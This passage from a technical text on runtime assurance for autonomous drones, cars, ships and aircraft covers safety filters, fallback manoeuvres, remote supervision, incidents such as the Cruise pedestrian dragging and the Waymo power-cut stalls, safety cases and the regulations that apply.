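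The first attempts failed because the learned rule opened the parachute on every flight. Reinforcement learning normally involves trying random actions to learn their effects, but a single random parachute deployment ended the mission. With a 1% chance of random deployment at each step, fewer than one flight in 100 would last 500 steps. The researchers solved this by starting the training from flights controlled by a simpler rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

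The trained rule consistently outperformed the fixed-distance rule, giving a better balance between staying inside the box and avoiding parachute landings. However, the fixed-distance rule was easy to beat because it ignored speed and wind. A rule that also subtracted the stopping distance, like the quadrotor's fence rule, would have been a stronger baseline.

The simulated parachute also affected only vertical motion. A real one would drift, and an 8 m/s wind could carry the drone about 80 m during a ten-second descent. The experiment shows that a learned rule can balance safety against interruptions, but the parachute model would need to be more realistic before anyone relied on the result.

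### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch can change abruptly from cruising to full braking. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a function h of the vehicle's state that is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. The filter lets h decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The rate constant γ determines how quickly the vehicle may use up its remaining room.

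For the quadrotor approaching a wall, h is the spare distance after braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The gap d shrinks at speed v. If u is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, then dh/dt = −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition and rearranging gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With braking of 4 m/s², a rate constant of 1 per second and a speed of 12 m/s, the limits are:

| Gap to the wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration towards the wall |
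|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 12 m | 0 m/s² |
| 24 m | 6 m | −2 m/s² |
| 18 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² |

At 12 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the drone may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it would have to brake at 2 m/s² or more at 24 m, and fully at 18 m. As long as the drone starts in the safe set, the filter never requires braking of more than 4 m/s², which the drone can deliver. As in the Simplex example, the calculation ignores reaction time. Allowing half a second would move each limit 6 m farther from the wall.

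The filter brakes more gently than the Simplex switch in the earlier example, but it intervenes sooner. If the primary controller keeps commanding a constant 12 m/s, the filter begins to slow the drone at 30 m, whereas the switch brakes fully, but only from 18.8 m. Raising the rate constant to 2 per second would delay the filter's first braking to 24 m but make it build up more sharply.

The filter sends the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller requested. If the controller asks a drone to accelerate toward a wall at 1 m/s² when the limit is −2 m/s², the filter sends −2 m/s². It doesn't restrict motion parallel to the wall, so the drone can keep moving along the wall while slowing its approach. When there are several rules, each adds a limit, and an optimiser looks for the closest command that satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller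 in case the optimiser finds none.

Using the gap alone, h = d, would not work. Its rate of change is −v whatever acceleration the controller commands, so the filter would have no acceleration limit to apply, even when the drone was moving too fast to stop.

### Blending commands on the X-62 VISTA

Finding a suitable h for an aircraft is difficult because its motion involves many variables. In Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the software simulates the backup manoeuvre and uses the smallest margin along the simulated path as h. It then mixes the primary controller's command with the backup's:

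command = (1 − λ) × primary command + λ × backup command

where λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive, and 1 otherwise. The constant β determines how close to the edge the backup starts to have a noticeable effect.

In the quadrotor example, suppose β is 0.2 per metre, the primary controller commands constant speed, and the backup is full braking. The blended command brakes at about 0.4 m/s² with a gap of 30 m, 1.2 m/s² at 24 m and 4 m/s² at 18 m. The method is practical for more complex vehicles because it doesn't need an optimiser or a calculation of how h changes with every variable. In an earlier test by the team, a quadrotor using the method stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence.

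In September 2024, the team tested the filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. A human pilot, rather than a learned controller, flew the aircraft and tried to break its limits. The filter could change the commands for roll rate and load factor (the force on the aircraft and pilot, in multiples of g). Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

The tests covered load factor, altitude, a geofence and combinations of these. In one, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet. In another, the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the geofence, and the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it. The aircraft completed all 14 test points in five flights without crossing an altitude limit or the geofence, but the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g.

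Singletary and colleagues attribute these overshoots to their simplified model of the aircraft's response. The filter kept the commanded load factor within its limits, and the model predicted that the actual load factor would stay there too. A margin inside each limit would have helped prevent the overshoots.

The flights also revealed weaknesses in the filter's design. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently because control alternated between the pilot and the backup. Stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The filter had no rule against this, and its model left out changes in airspeed.

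These results are good evidence that such a filter can work on a full-sized aircraft, although 14 test points are too few to establish a failure rate. Singletary is also chief executive of 3Laws, a company developing such technology, so independent tests would be useful. A learned controller might produce faster or stranger sequences of commands than the pilot tried.

### A predictive filter for a ship

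*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) combines a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a predictive safety filter. At each step, the filter takes the learned controller's command, predicts the ship's motion over a fixed horizon and searches for the smallest change that meets these conditions:

- The ship's velocities stay within their limits.
- The ship keeps a minimum distance from every observed obstacle.
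- The predicted motion ends in a state from which the ship can remain safe.

The last condition prevents the filter from accepting a path that is clear for the whole horizon but ends with the boat heading for a pier it cannot avoid. For example, a ten-second prediction could end with the survey boat 60 m from the pier and moving at 8 m/s. The boat would need 80 m to stop, so the filter would reject the path unless the boat had another way to stay safe.

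The filter can combine a small turn with a small reduction in thrust if that changes the learned command least, whereas a Simplex switch depends on one prepared manoeuvre. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step. Like the indoor drone's fence check, it therefore needs a default command in case the answer is late.

According to *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024), earlier work that combined such a filter with reinforcement learning on surface vessels gave promising results. An assessment of such a system should include the number of collisions with and without the filter, and how often the filter intervened.

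The 2024 design also adjusts the learned controller's reward when the filter has to change its command. This matters because a controller trained behind a filter can learn to rely on it. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) found that unless training penalised interventions, learned controllers for simulated satellites came to depend on runtime assurance to take over in risky states instead of learning safe behaviour themselves.

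### How far the guarantee extends

In a 2021 article, Hobbs and colleagues say that a proven runtime assurance system keeps the vehicle safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does. This guarantee holds in the mathematical model, but they add that it is invalid if the real vehicle departs significantly from that model.

Small errors in the model can have large effects. If each example vehicle starts braking at the last safe moment but its brakes are 20% weaker than assumed, it will reach the obstacle at about 45% of its original speed, which is 5.4 m/s for the quadrotor, 6.7 m/s for the car and 3.6 m/s for the boat. The heading check that failed to prevent the boat's collision in *Sim2Sea* also relied on an inaccurate model, since it assumed straight-line motion.

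Engineers can protect against this by requiring the rule to hold for the worst of a range of conditions. If the quadrotor's braking may fall to 3.2 m/s², its smallest safe gap at 12 m/s rises from 24 m to 28.5 m. The guarantee then covers any braking of at least 3.2 m/s², but the drone has less space to fly in.

An accurate state estimate matters just as much. If the quadrotor overestimates its distance to the wall by 3 m and brakes at the last moment this estimate allows, it will hit the wall at 4.9 m/s even if the braking works perfectly. A 3 m margin would prevent this but would not help with an obstacle that the sensors miss entirely.

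Wrong measurements can also make an intervention dangerous. If Auto GCAS had a false reading of which way was up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the aircraft unprotected.

The third condition is that the backup can handle the state in which it takes over. A failed motor could make a quadrotor's braking manoeuvre impossible, and switching controllers would not help. Backups for different hazards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may pull up and cross the fence, but one that considers both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids them.

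A proof that treats the primary controller as a black box can still depend on limits on its behaviour. In their drone-following example, Slagel and colleagues assume that the primary controller never exceeds a maximum speed, but a network that commands the motors directly might exceed it.

The quality of the primary controller still matters because the runtime assurance system can fail. If it fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, a controller that needs it on one flight in 100 would have an accident about once in 100,000 flights. A controller that needs it on every flight would have an accident about once in 1,000 flights. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

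## Fallback manoeuvres and human supervision

A backup controller can keep a vehicle from hitting something in the next few seconds. A fallback manoeuvre is the action that determines where the vehicle ends up afterwards. Engineers prepare several for each vehicle because every fallback is dangerous in some conditions.

### Fallbacks in the air, on land and on water

| Fallback | When it works well | When it is dangerous |
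|---|---|---|
| Drone: hover | The interruption is short | The battery is low, or the position estimate drifts and the drone drifts with it |
| Drone: loiter (circle over one place) | A fixed-wing drone cannot hover | The circle does not fit inside the permitted area |
| Drone: return to base | Position data are good | A new obstacle stands on the route, or a headwind drains the battery |
| Drone: land at once | The battery is low or a motor is failing | People, traffic or water are below |
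| Car: slow down | Visibility is poor or the brakes are weak | Faster traffic is close behind |
| Car: stop in lane | Perception is unreliable | The car is just past a bend, on a railway crossing or in an ambulance's way |
| Car: pull over | Perception works and the kerb is free | A cyclist is alongside, or a person is under the car |
| Boat: hold position | Thrusters and position data are good | The boat is in a shipping lane, or the current is too strong for the thrusters |
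| Boat: slow down | Visibility is poor | The rudder loses its effect, or the rules require the boat to hold its speed |
| Boat: turn away | There is clear water to one side | The turn leads into shallows or across another vessel's bow |

The car industry calls the end state of a fallback manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

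A fallback also has to work without whatever has failed. Pulling over requires the car to find a gap in the next lane and a free stretch of kerb. If the alarm came from a monitor on the perception software, stopping in the lane may be safer, because it needs little more than the brakes.

### A quadrotor that has lost its radio link

The delivery quadrotor can keep flying after it loses the link, but nobody can send it a warning about a new obstacle, such as the crane in Tolleson, or a command to land. Some operators may let the drone finish its delivery, but in this example the operator's rules require the flight to end.

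If the drone's position error is below 3 m, it first hovers for ten seconds in case the link comes back. The software then checks the table from top to bottom and uses the first row that applies. The limits are illustrative.

| Position error | Other conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 m | Enough battery to return with 2 minutes in reserve | Return along the surveyed route |
| Below 3 m | Enough battery to reach a prepared landing site with 2 minutes in reserve | Land there |
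| Below 3 m | Less battery than that | Land on the nearest ground that the map marks as empty |
| 3 m or more | The camera shows clear ground | Descend slowly towards it and land |
| 3 m or more | The camera shows no clear ground | Keep searching, and open the parachute before the battery runs out |

Suppose the drone is 1.2 km from base and has six minutes of battery left after the hover. In still air, it gets back in 100 seconds, with more than four minutes of battery to spare. Against a headwind of 8 m/s, which is still inside its operational design domain, its ground speed drops to 4 m/s. The return would then take five minutes and leave only one minute of battery, so the drone goes to the prepared site instead.

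The last two rows are needed because a jammer that blocks the radio link may also block satellite navigation. In that case, the drone skips the ten-second hover because it could drift up to 80 m in the same wind without position data.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in the next lane had hit the pedestrian first and thrown her into the car's path. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

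| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
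| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying still according to the type of collision. After one collision, a Cruise car pulled over and dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise told the US regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the software had misclassified the collision and that the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise changed the collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would not have moved.

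According to Koopman, the technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that looked for broken components would have found nothing. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person's. The car finally stopped when a check on its motion detected that the wheels were slipping. Without that check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

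Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. This seems right because the staff connected within about five seconds, so a short wait would have given them a chance to see the pedestrian and keep the car still. It would also have protected her despite the wrong classification, whereas Cruise's update depends on correct classification.

Koopman warns that parts of the reports are redacted and that readers should assume they show Cruise in the best possible light. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise says one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after it happened. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

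### Returning control to the learned software

The Cruise car returned to driving a twentieth of a second after it stopped. A safer design would be latched, like Auto GCAS, and would return control only when the vehicle had room to spare and met three further conditions:

- **The cause of the alarm has gone.** Silence from the monitor is not enough. A stationary car with failed brakes produces no braking residual, so the alarm stops even though the fault remains.
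- **The software's picture of the scene is up to date.** A network that uses a memory of recent images needs a few seconds of new ones first.
- **After a collision, the position of everyone nearby is known.** Koopman includes anyone who may be under the vehicle.

Engineers can add a trial period in which the learned software calculates commands but the vehicle does not follow them. The monitor checks these commands for, say, five seconds before the software takes over. Engineers can also limit how many times the software may attempt to take over. If the same alarm returns twice in ten minutes, the vehicle should end its journey, because the cause is evidently still there.

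After some events, a person should decide what the vehicle does next. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. In the Cruise case, a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did.

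### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

A fallback that relies on a person works only if somebody answers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at about 5 p.m. requests began arriving much faster than usual, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

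In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total is not a count of failures. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed the cars to park or return to their depots.

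*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a better idea of the harm. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency says its staff were too busy to record every incident, so the true number is probably higher.

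Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service does not move cars that are already stuck. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo later apologised at a city hearing and agreed with officials that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which could leave a car waiting in the same way. An earthquake could leave a whole fleet waiting at once, so the cars need a fallback that gets them out of the way without remote help.

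### Vehicles per operator

About 70 Waymo agents are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is roughly 43 cars per agent. Whether that is too many depends on how often the cars need help and whether they all need it at once.

Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so that 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, 50 arrive each minute and the agents are busy about a third of the time. Now suppose a power cut makes 800 of the cars send a request after every five minutes of driving. Those cars send about 145 requests a minute and the other 2,200 send about 37, so a queue forms. It levels off when the 800 cars wait a little over two minutes for each answer.

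About 20 more agents would prevent the queue, but they would have little to do on a normal day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information about dark signals there, and an alert warns staff when requests suddenly increase. Marking an area this way also removes some human checks. Waymo's filing does not include how often an agent's answer changed what the car was going to do, which is needed to judge whether removing those checks is safe.

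### Safety drivers, remote advisers and remote drivers

Developers often rely on human operators when something goes wrong. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, surveyed experts on how they monitor autonomous systems and handle violations. The most common monitoring methods were checking that variables stay within their ranges (29%), monitoring requirements (21%) and checking that commanded actions have the intended effect (16%). The most common ways of handling violations were notifying a human operator (30%), handing over control to one (20%) and autonomous action (16%).

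These figures are a weak guide to current practice. Only 34 people answered the monitoring question, and they did so in 2019, although the results appeared in 2025. Machine learning featured in 12% of the autonomous components described in the survey, and far more respondents worked on spacecraft than on cars. The percentages for handling violations add up to nearly 100 even though people could choose several answers, so they are probably shares of all answers rather than of respondents.

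"Human operator" can mean several different jobs:

| Role | What the person does | Vehicles per person | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Sits in the vehicle, watches it continuously and takes over when necessary | One | The driver can still act |
| Remote adviser | Answers questions or suggests a path while the software drives | Dozens | The vehicle continues, waits or pulls over on its own |
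| Remote driver | Steers and brakes over the link | One at a time | The vehicle must stop safely on its own |

The operator in the cabin of the *Sim2Sea* boat was a safety driver in this sense. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, contains seven US companies' answers to questions about their remote staff. Most remote staff at driverless car companies are advisers, but Tesla's can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. None of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

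The average one-way delay over the link ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American agents and 250 for those overseas. The senator's office treats such delays as a serious risk for all remote staff, but they matter much more for a remote driver than for someone who only gives the car advice. A quarter of a second makes little difference to a car waiting at a junction for advice, unless the scene changes.

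Remote driving tolerates less delay. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the driver takes one second to react and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the car. At 10 mph, the car travels about 7 m before it starts to brake. At 15 m/s (about 34 mph), it would travel 24 m, so a low speed limit for remote driving is sensible.

An adviser can also be wrong. The senator's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies told the office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. An adviser's answer should therefore pass through the same checks as a command from the learned controller.

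### How much time a safety driver has

A person in the driver's seat avoids the radio delay, but has less time to take over than the distance to an obstacle suggests. If a car approaching a stopped lorry at 15 m/s normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it starts braking 37.5 m away, and until then the safety driver has no reason to think anything is wrong. Full braking at 6 m/s² takes 18.75 m, which leaves 1.25 seconds to notice that the car is not slowing and press the pedal. A driver who always brakes before the software is due to is safer, but will never find out whether it would have braked.

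A sudden swerve leaves even less time. If the car accelerates sideways at 2 m/s² and the vehicle in the next lane is 1 m away, they touch after one second.

### The Avride crashes

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars that run driving software developed by Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) states that in every crash an operator was in the driver's seat, supervising the software. Videos of the crashes show cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

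According to *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026), only one of the crash reports mentions an operator trying to intervene. Other operators may have tried without the reports mentioning it. Avride told Carrier Management (2026), an insurance magazine, that the cars were mostly moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the crashes.

Three months later, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company acknowledged that the car could move sideways into the next lane with so little warning that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene". It also put the number of incidents behind NHTSA's investigation at 21, not 16, without explaining the difference.

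Lack of time convincingly explains the sideways crashes, but it is a less convincing explanation for the cars that hit stationary objects, because an attentive operator could often have seen those objects several seconds ahead. In those cases the operators may have been inattentive, or may have trusted the car to react until it was too late.

The Avride crash reports do not show how often safety drivers fail, because they leave out takeovers that prevented a crash. Avride examined its records of takeovers and near misses, which would be more useful for estimating this. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging in the Cruise case, and the Avride crashes are consistent with his argument. The Cruise car kept moving for about seven seconds after its first stop, which is ample time for a driver to brake.

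Avride's main correction was to restrict sideways manoeuvres and block lane changes when the software detects a possible conflict. It is also adding a collision warning for the operator. The restrictions will probably help more, because a warning that sounds after the car has begun to swerve leaves the operator about a second to react.

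## Making the safety case and meeting the rules for air, road and sea

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It explains which hazard each test result concerns and what the testers assumed, because a list of results without that information does not show whether a vehicle is safe enough.

### A safety case for the quadrotor's fence

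Suppose the operator of the delivery quadrotor wants to claim that it leaves its fenced area on no more than one flight in 100,000. Showing this by flying alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 flights without an exit. The fence monitor allows a shorter argument:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operational design domain (ODD), the quadrotor leaves the fenced area on no more than one flight in 100,000. |
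| Argument | The drone gets out only if the learned controller flies at the fence and the monitor then fails to stop it. The first happens on at most one flight in 1,000, and the second on at most one in 100 of those flights. |
| Evidence about the controller | In 3,000 flights, the monitor never had to intervene. |
| Evidence about the monitor | Engineers injected commands to cross the fence on 299 flights, and the drone stopped inside it every time. |
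| Evidence about the vehicle | With the heaviest parcel and an 8 m/s wind, the drone always braked at 4 m/s² or more and responded within half a second. |
| Assumption | The position error stays below 3 m. |
| Doubt that would defeat the claim | A false satellite signal could shift the measured position by 20 m. |

The 3,000 flights support one figure with 95% confidence, and the 299 fault tests support the other with the same confidence. The claim is true only if both figures are right, so the confidence in it is only about 90%.

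Safety engineers call the problem in the last row a defeater. A false signal misleads the controller and the monitor together, so their failure rates can no longer be multiplied. If it happens on one flight in 10,000 and always makes the drone cross the fence, it causes ten exits in 100,000 flights, ten times as many as the claim allows. The test flights would probably not reveal this. There is about a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 flights would encounter a false signal, and if one did, the monitor would still record no intervention.

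The engineers could add the camera check of position suggested earlier. If it caught 95% of the false signals, the remaining ones would cause 0.5 exits per 100,000 flights instead of 10. The total would be 1.5 with the one exit already allowed for, so the operator would still have to weaken the claim or collect more evidence.

People who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the vehicle is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer should therefore first read the doubts that a safety case lists, and if it lists none, it is probably incomplete.

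### UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise collision, led the work on it. The standard requires a safety case but sets no minimum number of test miles or maximum crash rate. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then checks the safety case.

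UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to claims in the safety case. For the quadrotor, one indicator could be the number of fence interventions per 1,000 flights, where the safety case allows an average of one. If the true average were one, four or more interventions would occur in less than 2% of 1,000-flight periods, so four interventions would be a good reason to reopen the case.

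Good indicators for cars are harder to find. GlobalAutoRegs, a database that summarises regulatory documents, describes European Commission research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. These indicators are useful for following trends across a fleet, but crashes are so rare that most of the short gaps flagged by the distance indicator would still come from uneventful driving.

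ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed processor. The Cruise collision involved a misclassification but no such fault. ISO 21448 requires developers to reduce the dangerous situations they know about, search for unknown ones, and continue searching once the vehicle is in service.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both standards to learned components in road vehicles. Developers must set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. They must also plan what to measure during operation.

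The three documents call for different work on a car that might miss a pedestrian in fog. Under ISO 21448, engineers identify fog as a condition that can cause a miss and decide whether to exclude it from the ODD. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they show how much fog the training data contained and how often the network still fails. Under UL 4600, they fit these results into an argument about the whole car, including whether its monitor detects fog in time. All three are voluntary unless a regulator or a customer's contract makes them compulsory.

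### ASTM F3269 and an aircraft on a runway

ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify by conventional means. Like the Simplex architecture, it surrounds such a function with a monitor, a switch and at least one backup. It also includes a check on incoming data. The developer has to show that these parts are trustworthy enough for the hazard involved.

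He, Schumann and Yu describe a NASA and Boeing design inspired by the standard in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*. As in TaxiNet, a network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The monitor typically runs once or ten times a second and compares the network's output with other aircraft signals and with trusted data, such as readings from a second sensor. If it detects a serious violation, the switch replaces the network with a fallback. The fallback can be a position estimate based on speed and heading, or a stop and a call to a remote operator.

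One of their rules raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10° lasts for over ten seconds. At 5 m/s, an aircraft with a 10° error would move almost 9 m sideways in that time. The rule can catch a slow drift, but it could not enforce the 1.5 m limit that Boeing set for TaxiNet. A monitor can therefore meet the standard's general structure even if its individual rules are too loose.

The same work shows how easily a developer could choose a threshold to suit the software. In simulations from various starting positions and headings, almost no runs passed when the aircraft was allowed to deviate 30 feet from the centreline. About half passed at 40 feet, and all passed at 50 feet. A developer could adopt 50 feet and report a perfect record. The researchers point out that a large threshold would let the aircraft leave the runway, so the limit has to be based on the width of the pavement.

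### Whether a monitor lowers the bar for the learned part

Developers like runtime assurance because it reduces the testing needed for a safety case. In the quadrotor's case, if the monitor fails at most once in 100 attempts, the learned controller only has to avoid the fence on 999 flights in 1,000. Showing this takes 3,000 test flights, compared with 300,000 without the monitor.

Engineers already make similar trade-offs with conventional software. ISO 26262 lets them assign the whole of the strictest safety requirement to one of two sufficiently independent parts, and the other then needs only ordinary quality management. SAE's aircraft development guideline, ARP4754, is stricter. When two independent parts guard against a catastrophic failure, neither may fall below the third of five assurance levels. A neural network on a large aircraft would therefore still have to meet a demanding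 standard, however good its monitor was.

The trade also depends on the monitor being simpler than the part it watches. A fence monitor needs only a position, a speed and a formula. A monitor that catches every missed pedestrian has to find pedestrians itself, and the best-known way to do that is with another neural network. Waymo's trajectory checker illustrates this difficulty, since it is also AI-based. A lidar check that brakes for anything solid in the car's path is much simpler, but it can brake for steam or a plastic bag.

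Another condition is that the vehicle has a safe fallback action. A quadrotor can hover when it reaches its geofence, but a car on a motorway would endanger the traffic behind it if it braked hard every time its monitor detected a possible problem.

A lower standard for the learned part is therefore reasonable for hazards such as crossing a fence or exceeding a speed limit, where the monitor has its own trustworthy measurement and the backup works, but not for perception in general. Even where a lower standard is justified, some of the effort saved on the learned controller goes into the monitor, the backup and proving that a single cause won't disable both.

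### Which rules are binding

In these rules, "monitoring" can mean detecting deviation during the journey, which software on the vehicle does, or tracking how the whole fleet performs, which the company or the government does. The table shows the legal position in late 2026.

| Text | Status | Monitoring during operation |
|---|---|---|
| EU drone operating rules (Regulation 2019/947) | Binding | Depends on the operator's risk assessment, which can require an in-flight check that the drone is within its bounds |
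| EASA's machine-learning guidance | Guidance | On board: the system checks that its inputs are within its design limits |
| US rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (Part 108) | Proposed in August 2025, and binding only once a final version takes effect | Depends on the final text and the technical standards accepted under it |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Not in force before the end of January 2027 | Fleet: the manufacturer monitors and reports performance |
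| EU automated-driving rules (Regulation 2022/1426) | Binding | Both: the system detects faults and the limits of its ODD, and the manufacturer monitors cars in service |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | Fleet: the government must monitor general performance |
| US federal guidance on automated driving | Voluntary | Fleet monitoring is a proposed topic |
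| California's driverless-testing rules | Binding in California | The company monitors each vehicle's status and radio link continuously |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | On board: systems detect whether they are within their ODD |

### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance in 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, but leaves more independent systems for later, which is a significant gap for a delivery drone that chooses its own path. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications and guidance on trustworthy AI, its first step towards rules on the subject. The proposal is not binding, but it gives developers a good idea of the evidence EASA will want.

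For now, most advanced drone operations in Europe depend on the risk assessment and permit described earlier. A learned controller doesn't need separate approval, but the national authority can ask how the operator would contain it if it failed.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a process for developing machine-learning components for aviation (ARP6983/ED-324). The work focuses on components whose training is finished before they enter service. In 2022, He et al. described such certification standards as still under development. Even a finished industry standard has legal effect only when an authority accepts it as a way of meeting its rules, so a developer should ask the authority before relying on one.

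In the United States, someone must ordinarily keep a small drone in sight. Companies such as Wing, Zipline and Amazon deliver beyond that range under air-carrier certificates and exemptions. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, which would replace case-by-case permission with general rules for flights at or below 400 feet. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets technical standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining a conventional type certificate. A standard like F3269 would have much more practical force if the FAA accepted it for this purpose. Who checks the declarations would then matter a great deal, because an outsider would find it hard to judge a declaration without the underlying safety case.

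### Road vehicles under the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for cars that drive themselves without a driver's supervision. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum approved identical rules under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), countries implement the 1998 version through their own domestic procedures.

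The vote did not make the rules binding. The official notice for Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is dated 30 July and gives the parties six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) said that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. A country may also agree to the regulation but choose not to apply it at first.

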